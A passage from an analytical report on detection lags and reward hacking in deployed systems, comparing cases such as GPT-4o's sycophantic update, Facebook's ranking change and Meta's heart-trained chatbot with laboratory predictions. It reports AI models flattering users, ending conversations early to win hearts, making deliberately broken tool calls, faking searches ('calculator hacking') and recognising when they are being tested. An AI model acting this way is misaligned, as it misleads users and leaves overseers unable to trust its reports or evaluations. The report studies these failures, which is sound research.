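The table gives five dates for each case because a single figure for the lag doesn't show when the delays occurred. Staff may warn of a problem long before managers accept it, and managers may accept it long before they fix it or tell the public. "By" marks the latest possible date where the exact one is unknown.

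| Case | Deployment | First internal warning | Recognition by those in charge | Correction | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | Before launch (disputed whether anyone named sycophancy) | 27 April 2025 | 27–29 April 2025 | 26–27 April 2025; full account 2 May |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking change | January 2018 (announced) | Summer 2018 (disputed) | By April 2020 | Partial, from spring 2020 | September 2021 |
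| YouTube's watch-time period | 2012 | Unknown | By 2015 | From 2015, exact date unknown | By 2019 |
| Health care algorithm | By 2013 | None known | By 2019 | New label tested; date of use unknown | 2019 |
| Project Mercury | Facebook in use since 2004 | About 2020 | Disputed | None known | November 2025 |
| Coding assistants (Copilot's acceptance rate) | 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Made, date unknown | After 2022, date unknown |

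The steps don't always come in this order. OpenAI's testers had doubts before the launch, and Sam Altman acknowledged the problem over the weekend, before the rollback, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The company's first statement followed late on 29 April (VentureBeat, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025).

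Facebook's dates are less certain. Hagey and Horwitz treat the user surveys of summer 2018 as an early sign of trouble, although Facebook's internal comparison pointed the other way. In April 2020, 27 months after Zuckerberg announced the change, Anna Stepanov described briefing him on possible fixes. Another official had received BuzzFeed's complaint in autumn 2018, so some of those in charge may have recognised the problem much earlier. In August 2021, 16 months after Stepanov's account, Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The public learned of the internal memos the next month, when the Wall Street Journal published the story that CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) discusses.

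Project Mercury is an imperfect fit for the table because it tested Facebook as a whole rather than a metric, and Meta denies that the pilot established any harm. Sources also differ on when it began. The court filing dates it to late 2019, according to Newsio's *Meta halted internal research suggesting social media harm, court filing alleges* (2025), while Insurance Journal calls it a 2020 project. Either way, about five years passed between the study and its disclosure.

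### Warnings without numbers

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and was researching emotional reliance, but its launch tests covered neither. So testers had only their impressions, rather than a score like those for maths, to weigh against the favourable A/B results.

Preferring the numbers wasn't unreasonable in general. A company that let a few testers' unease override every successful trial would block many good releases.

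The warnings at Facebook were more specific. In April 2019 a data scientist cited complaints from publishers and political operatives in proposing to limit "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster.

The company had to weigh these complaints against MSI, which it could measure precisely. Its measures of user satisfaction were much less precise, and Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal document that described them as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". If a proposal lowered MSI, the company could therefore measure the drop, but it might not detect any benefit to users.

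### Effects that arrive late or affect only some people

Tests can also end before the damage appears. Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues estimated that a ranking change takes about a month to have half its final effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test measures 15 per cent of it and a two-week test measures 28 per cent. With equally noisy data, detecting 28 per cent of an effect takes about 13 times as many users as detecting all of it.

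Short tests may have contributed to YouTube's three-year delay between rewarding watch time and asking viewers whether they valued that time, though YouTube hasn't explained the delay. A test of the usual length would have counted against its demotion of tabloid-style videos. In a later experiment that made YouTube's home page more varied, the benefit was still growing after more than four months.

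In the health care case, the algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients, so a check of its overall accuracy would not have revealed the disparity. A developer also could not have found it using only the algorithm's inputs, which did not include race.

Harm to a minority is hard to detect in an average. Suppose a test needs 10,000 people from a group to detect a certain harm to them. If the group makes up a tenth of all users and nobody else is harmed, the average harm is a tenth as large. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a test that looks only at the average needs 100 times as many people, or a million users. An analyst who knows which group to examine needs only 100,000 users, since about 10,000 of them will belong to it.

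Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that ranking changes often have very different effects depending on users' country, age or frequency of use. Others found that most changes affect most groups in similar proportions.

### Reasons not to look

Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told US senators in written answers that company lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage. He says they often told him that whole studies or methods were off limits because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results. If so, Meta had no internal warning of some gaps because it chose not to do the research that could have revealed them. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that unredacted court documents also describe Meta rejecting internal efforts to study teenagers' health.

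Project Mercury is the clearest alleged case of a company that looked for the gap and withheld the result. The plaintiffs allege in their filing that Meta still told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta disputes the allegations, and its spokesman accuses the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes".

A senior Meta data analyst gave a Tennessee jury another reason for secrecy. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports his testimony that an earlier leak had shown the danger of user research being "misinterpreted and misrepresented". That danger is real, but secrecy makes it worse, because outsiders then see only what a leaker or a lawyer selects. Meta has, however, published some research with academics, including the large deactivation experiments of 2020.

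### What users can see for themselves

ChatGPT users could see the sycophancy in a single reply, such as one about a soggy cereal cafe. Complaints came quickly, and OpenAI recognised the problem about two days after completing the release.

Patients scored by the health care algorithm couldn't notice the gap themselves, because those who missed the threshold for extra care couldn't see that healthier people had scored above it. To find the gap, someone had to compare thousands of scores with medical records across two groups. Similarly, Facebook users could dislike an angry feed without knowing whether the old ranking would have shown them a calmer one.

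The two-day figure also depends on counting from the April update. The lag was about a month if one counts from the late-March version of GPT-4o, which was reportedly sycophantic too. The April update probably stood out because it differed so much from the model people had used the day before. If OpenAI had made the same change in ten small steps, users might have taken much longer to notice.

### The gaps missing from the table

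Any list of detection lags leaves out the gaps that nobody has found. Suppose 100 systems went into use five years ago, each with a different gap between its proxy and its objective:

| Time needed to find the gap | Number of systems | Found so far? |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | 20 | Yes |
| 1 year | 20 | Yes |
| 3 years | 20 | Yes |
| 8 years | 20 | No |
| 20 years | 20 | No |

A researcher today would know of 60 of the 100 gaps, with a median lag of one year and a mean of about 1.3 years. For all 100, the median is three years and the mean is 6.4 years. If nobody ever found the last 20, the median would still be three years, but the mean would grow without limit.

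Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, but they know who those patients are and can record each one as having survived "more than five years". The same correction isn't possible here because nobody has a list of undiscovered gaps.

Newer products will also seem to have shorter lags than older ones because they haven't been in use as long, even if companies haven't become any better at finding problems. A gap found by the end of 2026 in a coding assistant launched in 2022 can have gone unnoticed for at most about five years.

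Some missing cases would lower the average lag instead, because a company that fixes a faulty reward within an afternoon may never mention it. But most of these are faults a team can see on its own dashboard. When detecting a gap requires a comparison group or an unusual survey, the gaps missing from the record are more likely to be long-lasting, so the known lags probably understate the typical lag for that kind of gap.

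Which cases are known also depends on who disclosed information. *Mountains of Evidence*, written by critics of Meta for After Babel, describes a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies that became public through leaks or litigation. Other companies may have had similar warnings in documents that never became public.

### What a holdout group would have caught

Companies can find slow effects by keeping a random group of users, called a holdout group, on the old version, typically for six to twelve months. Facebook has kept one since 2013, assigning a small random share of new users to a group that sees almost no ads. In 2022, this group made up 0.5 per cent of users. That year, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), some from the holdout group and some who saw ads as usual. They offered each person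 a randomly chosen sum to give up Facebook for a month, and said that some of the offers would be real.

People who saw ads spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook. But the median value users placed on a month's access was $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without, a statistically insignificant difference. The drop in time spent suggested that ads made Facebook worse for users, but their valuations did not confirm this, although the study could have missed a difference of less than about $3.

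The holdout had existed for nine years by then. Facebook kept it to monitor whether its systems were working as expected, and the researchers "stumbled upon" it, according to Collis's slides, which share the paper's title. A holdout group helps people notice a gap sooner only if someone measures the right outcome in it.

Holdouts can also be expensive. Facebook's parent company had revenue of $86 billion in 2020, nearly all from advertising. If the people in its holdout would have brought in average revenue, withholding ads from 0.5 per cent of users cost about $430 million a year. Most holdouts don't give up advertising revenue, but engineers have to maintain an old version and some users don't get improvements. The new version may also change several times during the experiment, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the result.

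A longer holdout might have revealed YouTube's problem sooner. It would have helped less with Facebook's 2018 change, because Facebook already had a six-month holdout, and publishers' angrier posts reached users inside and outside it. To measure that effect, Facebook would have had to keep the old ranking for whole countries or other largely separate communities. That would have left far fewer units to compare and made it harder to separate the ranking's effect from local politics.

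### Predicting the long term from two weeks

Companies can't run a year-long test of every change. They can instead use a surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from short-term data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested a simple version at Netflix. It predicts a user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days:

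predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Y₁ is the outcome on the first day, Y₂ on the second, and so on. The company estimates the β weights from users it has already observed for all 63 days. It then applies the formula to both groups in a new test, and the difference between their average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

In the Netflix study, decisions based on the two-week index matched those based on two-month data 95 per cent of the time. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most results were statistically insignificant by either method. Of every 100 changes that would have passed on the two-month data, 65 passed on the index. About 17 others passed on the index but would not have passed on the two-month data, though none of them was significantly harmful at two months.

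Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running 53 per cent more tests, while two-week tests could allow it to run up to 300 per cent more. For a company looking for improvements, the shorter test is probably the better choice. But the calculation does not cover harm that appears after two months, because neither method would have detected it.

The index also depends on two assumptions described in *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026). Surrogacy means that once the index is known, knowing which version a user received gives no further information about the long-term outcome. Comparability means that the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in the old data as in the new test.

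Permanent changes can easily violate the first assumption. Two people might search equally often in their first week on Bing, but the one with the worse ranking will still get worse results in week eight. Huang and colleagues try to address this by basing the prediction on the version a user receives as well as the user's characteristics and short-term behaviour. Their method outperformed existing ones on two WeChat experiments, each with more than a million users.

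A 21-month experiment with audio ads at Pandora showed that predictions from ordinary user data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with elaborate statistical controls. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. Those experiments produce data slowly. Hohnhold and colleagues usually needed about three months for each study of Google's ads, so they had very few data points for building a model. The model worked for changes to ad quality, but they found changes to the user interface much harder to predict.

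A good surrogate might have helped YouTube see earlier that a drop in watch time could be followed by an increase. But a surrogate doesn't help detect that the long-term outcome it predicts is the wrong objective. If that outcome had been how often users returned, a surrogate would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because the early data showed users returning more.

Some of the gaps could have been found sooner without waiting a year or relying on a prediction. Researchers had published tests for sycophancy in 2023, and OpenAI could have adapted them, though this would have taken some staff time and perhaps delayed the launch. The records that exposed the health care algorithm dated from 2013 to 2015, so its maker or a hospital could have made the comparison years earlier if it had been willing to link the scores to patients' race and health. METR's first timed trial of coding assistants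 involved 246 tasks of about two hours each and paid developers $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000 in pay, which is a small sum for any company selling these tools.

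## Which laboratory findings do the deployed cases confirm or contradict?

The deployed cases support one of the six laboratory predictions outright and parts of three others. They leave the other two untested, though there is some evidence against both. A timed trial or a comparison with medical records can show that a proxy went wrong, but it is harder to show that it went wrong in the way laboratory experiments predict, because those experiments concern what happens as optimization for the proxy increases.

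| Laboratory prediction | Verdict from deployed systems |
|---|---|
| The objective peaks and then falls while the proxy keeps rising | Fall supported, peak untested |
| More optimisation pressure widens the gap | Supported for a heavier weight on the proxy, untested for more capable models |
| The fall can be sudden, with little warning from weaker versions | Untested |
| A good correlation beforehand does not protect the objective | Supported |
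| Leaving out or replacing part of the goal does more harm than weighting it wrongly | Untested |
| Training on approval can produce behaviour aimed at susceptible users, which averages may hide | Hiding supported, targeting untested |

### A chatbot trained at three settings

The closest deployed counterpart to a laboratory experiment is Meta's comparison of three versions of its AI chatbot, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Their training differed only in the weight given to predicted "Love" reactions, the hearts users can put on a reply. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

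| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Exploitation visible to researchers | No | No | Yes |

The helpfulness score came from another model, which Meta had trained on expert annotators' choices and also used as a reward for all three versions.

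About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Per 100,000 replies, the heaviest weight produced about 28 more hearts and 2,080 more replies containing "bye". Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the heaviest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing.

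### Does the objective rise before it falls?

In a testbed, researchers can track both the proxy score and the true reward throughout training. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that under ordinary reinforcement learning, a model's proxy score levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. Its true reward rose to 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data and to zero after two.

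No deployed case shows the real objective rising to a peak and then falling as selection on the proxy gets stronger. A company would have to measure the objective at three or more selection strengths to find such a peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once as selection gets stronger. Two measurements could therefore fall on either side of a peak without revealing it.

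Meta tested three weights, and the helpfulness score was lower at both positive weights than at zero. Helpfulness may have peaked at some weight below 0.1 or fallen from the start. GPT-4o is the other strong case of a decline. Users in the A/B tests liked the April version, but OpenAI later judged it worse than the one it replaced. OpenAI has not published scores for earlier versions that would show whether quality rose before it fell.

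The best evidence against a peak comes from Pandora, the internet radio service, which randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listening fell in a nearly straight line as advertising increased from the lightest level to the heaviest (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*).

Whether there is a peak also depends on whose objective one measures. Listening time is a rough guide to what listeners get from the service, but Pandora also needs people to hear ads. If *a* is the number of ads per hour, the fitted line puts listening in the final month at 107.6 − 2.08*a*, where 100 is the level in the control group. The total number of ads heard is then roughly

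a(107.6 − 2.08a),

which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n sampling. It would peak at about 26 ads per hour, but the heaviest group heard about five. Between the lightest and heaviest groups, ads per hour rose by 84 per cent and ads heard by about 75 per cent, a small shortfall. The experiment stopped a fifth of the way to the supposed peak, so it can't show whether the peak exists.

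### Does more pressure widen the gap?

Meta's test is the strongest deployed evidence that optimizing a proxy harder does more harm to the real goal. Tripling the weight on hearts roughly tripled the gain in hearts and quadrupled the loss in helpfulness. The ratio for hearts is imprecise, because the confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1 to 19 per cent. A less troubling explanation for the loss, also suggested in the paper, is that training is limited, so using more of it to increase hearts leaves less for helpfulness. In that case the model may have improved less at being helpful without learning to exploit anything.

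Among the deployed cases, Pandora's ad-load experiment comes closest to deliberately varying one setting and measuring the result at many levels. Each extra ad per hour cut listening by about 2.1 per cent, and Goli and colleagues found no significant departure from a linear relationship. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, and ended up about three times as large as a month-long test would have suggested. However, people set the number of ads, and no learning system was searching for new ways to raise a score, so the experiment can't show how pressure leads a system to find an exploit.

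Facebook's advertising holdout suggests the opposite, since users who saw ads valued the service about as much as those who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads either bother people little or bring benefits that offset the annoyance. The holdout compared only two levels of advertising.

Newer coding tools are another apparent counterexample to this prediction, but they don't show what a more capable model would have done with the old reward. Developers in METR's studies were slower with the tools of early 2025 and probably faster with the more capable ones that followed. A laboratory test would enlarge the model and keep the reward the same, but the companies changed the reward too. GitHub stopped relying on the acceptance rate, and Cursor penalised the exploits it found. Coding tools also developed from autocomplete into agents.

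The gap between the proxy and the real goal can also widen while the real goal improves. In Demirer and colleagues' data, developers released more software once they had agents as well as autocomplete, but the amount of code they wrote grew much faster. As far as is known, nobody trained these models to maximise lines of code, so this case doesn't test the prediction either.

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that a shortcut that looks harmless in a controlled test can become a massive failure as models become more capable and more widely used. The deployed cases don't test that claim, or another of Pan and colleagues' findings, that giving agents more precise controls or better information lowered the true reward while the proxy hardly changed. A company that tracked only the proxy would not see such a drop.

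### Was GPT-4o's change a phase transition?

Users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy almost overnight, but that doesn't show that it arose through a phase transition. OpenAI had released only five major updates to the model in about a year, so users would have seen sudden changes even if the behaviour had developed smoothly during training. To identify a phase transition, OpenAI would have to train a series of versions between the old model and the new one and find a sharp change between two neighbouring versions.

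Meta tested an intermediate version, and its results look gradual. When the researchers read the replies, they saw a sharp threshold, with exploitation only at the heaviest weight. But about three-fifths of the increase in goodbyes had already happened at the lighter weight, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The best deployed example of a sudden fall is Cursor's Composer, whose editing fell steeply until the company changed its reward. But this happened during continued training on one reward, while a phase transition in the laboratory sense occurs when models cross a threshold of capability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found such a threshold in one coding testbed, where only models above a certain size visibly cheated.

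Later releases of ChatGPT suggest that how often one version misbehaves often helps predict how often the next will. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models. They forecast each new model's rates by having it write the next reply in real conversations with its predecessor. For GPT-5.4, these forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5.

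The other eleven changed more, and simulation predicted eight of them better than the simple assumption did. A new kind of behaviour had also appeared earlier, with GPT-5.1. In "calculator hacking", the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The study doesn't establish that this behaviour appeared at a threshold of capability. The steps between these releases may also have been too small to produce the kind of jump Pan and colleagues saw when they made networks at least 100 times larger.

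### Did a good correlation protect the objective?

Meta had good reasons to trust hearts as a proxy. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Predicted hearts had also closely matched real ones across ten earlier versions of the model, none of which Meta had trained to earn hearts. During training, predicted hearts and helpfulness generally rose and fell together.

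Yet when Meta trained a chatbot on predicted hearts, its helpfulness score fell and it said goodbye more often. People had put hearts on goodbyes at the end of good conversations, but a chatbot can say goodbye early without first providing a good conversation. This is the clearest support for the prediction from a deployed system, although competition for training budget may explain some of the fall in helpfulness.

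### Proxies that held up

Proxies have worked well in many other cases. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a live test at OTTO, a German online shop. Offline metrics are scores that engineers calculate from past data. The researchers used one recommendation model for several groups of customers, with a different balance of these metrics for each group. They found significant links between offline metrics and live clicks, purchases after a click and units sold. Units sold is close to the shop's goal, though it doesn't show whether customers were happy with what they bought.

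The two-week tests at Netflix that Zhang and colleagues studied are another example. Sigerson and colleagues also cite Microsoft researchers who found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Participants in their workshop agreed that elaborate predictions often do no better than the simplest proxy, which is the early effect on the metric the company cares about in the long run.

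OpenAI's simulated conversations also predicted real misbehaviour fairly well. Across three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering may fix.

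These successes don't contradict the prediction, because they involved little optimisation pressure. Netflix used its proxy to judge changes that engineers had already designed, and OTTO varied the balance of metrics within one model. Meta, by contrast, ran roughly 10,000 training steps with its proxy as one of the rewards. A proxy that correlates well with the real goal is useful for choosing among ordinary changes, but it is much less reliable once a system trains on it.

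### Is a missing goal worse than a wrong weight?

The health care algorithm, which predicted cost instead of the need for care, supports this prediction most strongly. Meta's chatbot is the strongest evidence against it, because raising a single weight from 0.1 to 0.3 made exploitation visible.

But deployed rewards can fit more than one of these categories. Pan and colleagues gave the wrong weight to things the designers really wanted, such as smoother driving. Hearts and thumbs-up ratings are only stand-ins for what designers want, so giving them too much weight also replaces part of the goal with something else. The GPT-4o update is also hard to classify, because OpenAI thinks the balance between its reward signals shifted, but the company also had no launch test for sycophancy.

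None of the deployed studies compares different kinds of flaw in the same system, so they add little to the thin laboratory evidence.

### Did chatbots single out susceptible users?

In the laboratory, a chatbot learned to give harmful advice to the few simulated users who rewarded it and sensible advice to everyone else. The closest evidence from a deployed system is that Meta's gains in hearts were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, which people who depend on a chatbot may use it for more often. But Meta compared types of conversation rather than types of user, and a more cheerful tone may suit these conversations better than others.

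The mental health crises among ChatGPT users don't establish targeting either, because a model that flatters everyone equally could still do the most harm to the people most ready to believe it. To show targeting, researchers would have to find that the model answers the same question differently for susceptible users, and that training on approval caused the difference.

There is better evidence that averages hide problems. OpenAI's A/B tests gave favourable overall results for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) simulated 80 A/B tests with public data on advertising and video recommendations. A score that combined correlation with a check for groups of users in which the proxy pointed the wrong way was much better at identifying unreliable proxies than correlation alone. Sigerson and colleagues note that short tests are also biased, because they include too many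 very active users and miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test.

### What testbeds leave out

No deployed case shows a complete rise and fall in the true reward, possibly because companies change the proxy when people complain, whereas a researcher with a testbed can keep training until the true reward collapses. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Meta's researchers write that "friendliness hacks" put a hard limit on how far they optimise for hearts. Such corrections should also keep the gap between the proxy and the real goal smaller in deployment than in the laboratory, but only when people can see the fault. Composer's users, for example, did not correct its falling number of edits.

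Users also change, while the true reward in most testbeds stays fixed. Pandora's listeners and Google's users both adjusted gradually to the ads they received. If a system also changes what people want, further optimization may make its results worse by their old preferences but better by their new ones, so there would no longer be a single curve of true reward like the one laboratory studies measure.

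In deployment, publishers and advertisers also respond to the proxy, as when publishers made angrier posts to rank higher on Facebook. Most laboratory testbeds contain only one learner and nobody else trying to profit from its reward. Ordinary A/B tests miss similar responses, as Hohnhold and colleagues point out. The full gap between the proxy and the real goal may therefore be larger than either kind of experiment shows.

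Companies also combine several proxies, which can compensate for one another. Meta's model for predicting hearts gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely like being refused. Filtering the data barely helped, so Meta left the bias in and relied on a separate safety reward to counter it. A testbed with one flawed reward may therefore overstate the harm that reward would do in a real product. But it will also miss failures that arise from the combination, as with GPT-4o, where each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial separately.

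Simulations also have flaws that agents can exploit. Some of Pan and colleagues' game-playing agents found a bug that kept their plane stationary while the game continued, which earned a high reward for surviving without shooting. Such exploits are not limited to simulators, since Composer did much the same thing in a live product when it deliberately made broken tool calls.

A language model may also recognise that it is in a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, the model labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional tests as tests, and about 5 per cent of those from real conversations. It also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 76 per cent of reward-hacking tests, but in 0.12 per cent of real conversations. If such reasoning affects whether a model cheats, its cheating rate in a testbed may poorly predict how often it cheats in use.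 This concern doesn't apply to the small networks that drove cars or dosed insulin, because they couldn't reason about being tested.

### How much can the cases prove?

People study famous failures because they failed, so these cases can't show how often proxies go wrong. But a single failure is enough to show that a proxy can fail even when it correlates well with the real goal. Collections of ordinary cases, such as Netflix's 200 tests and OpenAI's record, are more useful for estimating frequency. Across four GPT-5-series releases, calculator hacking is the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT. Even these collections leave out experiments that companies stopped early.

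Some of the deployed failures inspired the laboratory work, so they can't independently confirm it. For example, Pan and colleagues begin by citing YouTube, where they say a focus on watch time harmed user satisfaction.

Making several changes at once mainly weakens conclusions drawn from GPT-4o, including any claim that the thumbs signal alone made it sycophantic. The versions in Meta's experiment differed in only one weight, so that weight caused the changes in the results, but the experiment doesn't show how.

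Reference measures contain errors too, and these can make a proxy look better than it is. Suppose a company runs 100 tests of changes that do nothing. In some tests, the group with the new version will by chance have more active people, who both click more and return more often. Across the 100 tests, clicks will seem to predict return visits even though no change affected either. Sigerson and colleagues warn that this shared error biases comparisons between short-term and long-term effects, which weakens some of the evidence that proxies track the real goal. One remedy is to split the users in each test at random and compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on return visits in the other. Chance differences between the test groups in one half are independent of those in the other, so the false link should disappear.

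Splitting the users doesn't help if the reference measure leaves out part of the objective. People may listen to the radio longer out of habit, and Meta's helpfulness score is one model's prediction of what annotators would prefer. The size of a gap between the proxy and the real goal is therefore less certain than its direction, particularly when there is only one reference measure.

The hardest problem is that companies rarely publish how strongly they optimise. OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-4o's reward signals. Meta published its weights, but a weight of 0.3 can't be converted into the KL divergence that Gao and colleagues used to locate the point where further optimisation makes a system worse. Since a weight of 0.3 applies more pressure than 0.1, comparisons within one system can still test whether the gap between the proxy and the real goal widens with pressure, but they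 can't show how close a product is to that point.
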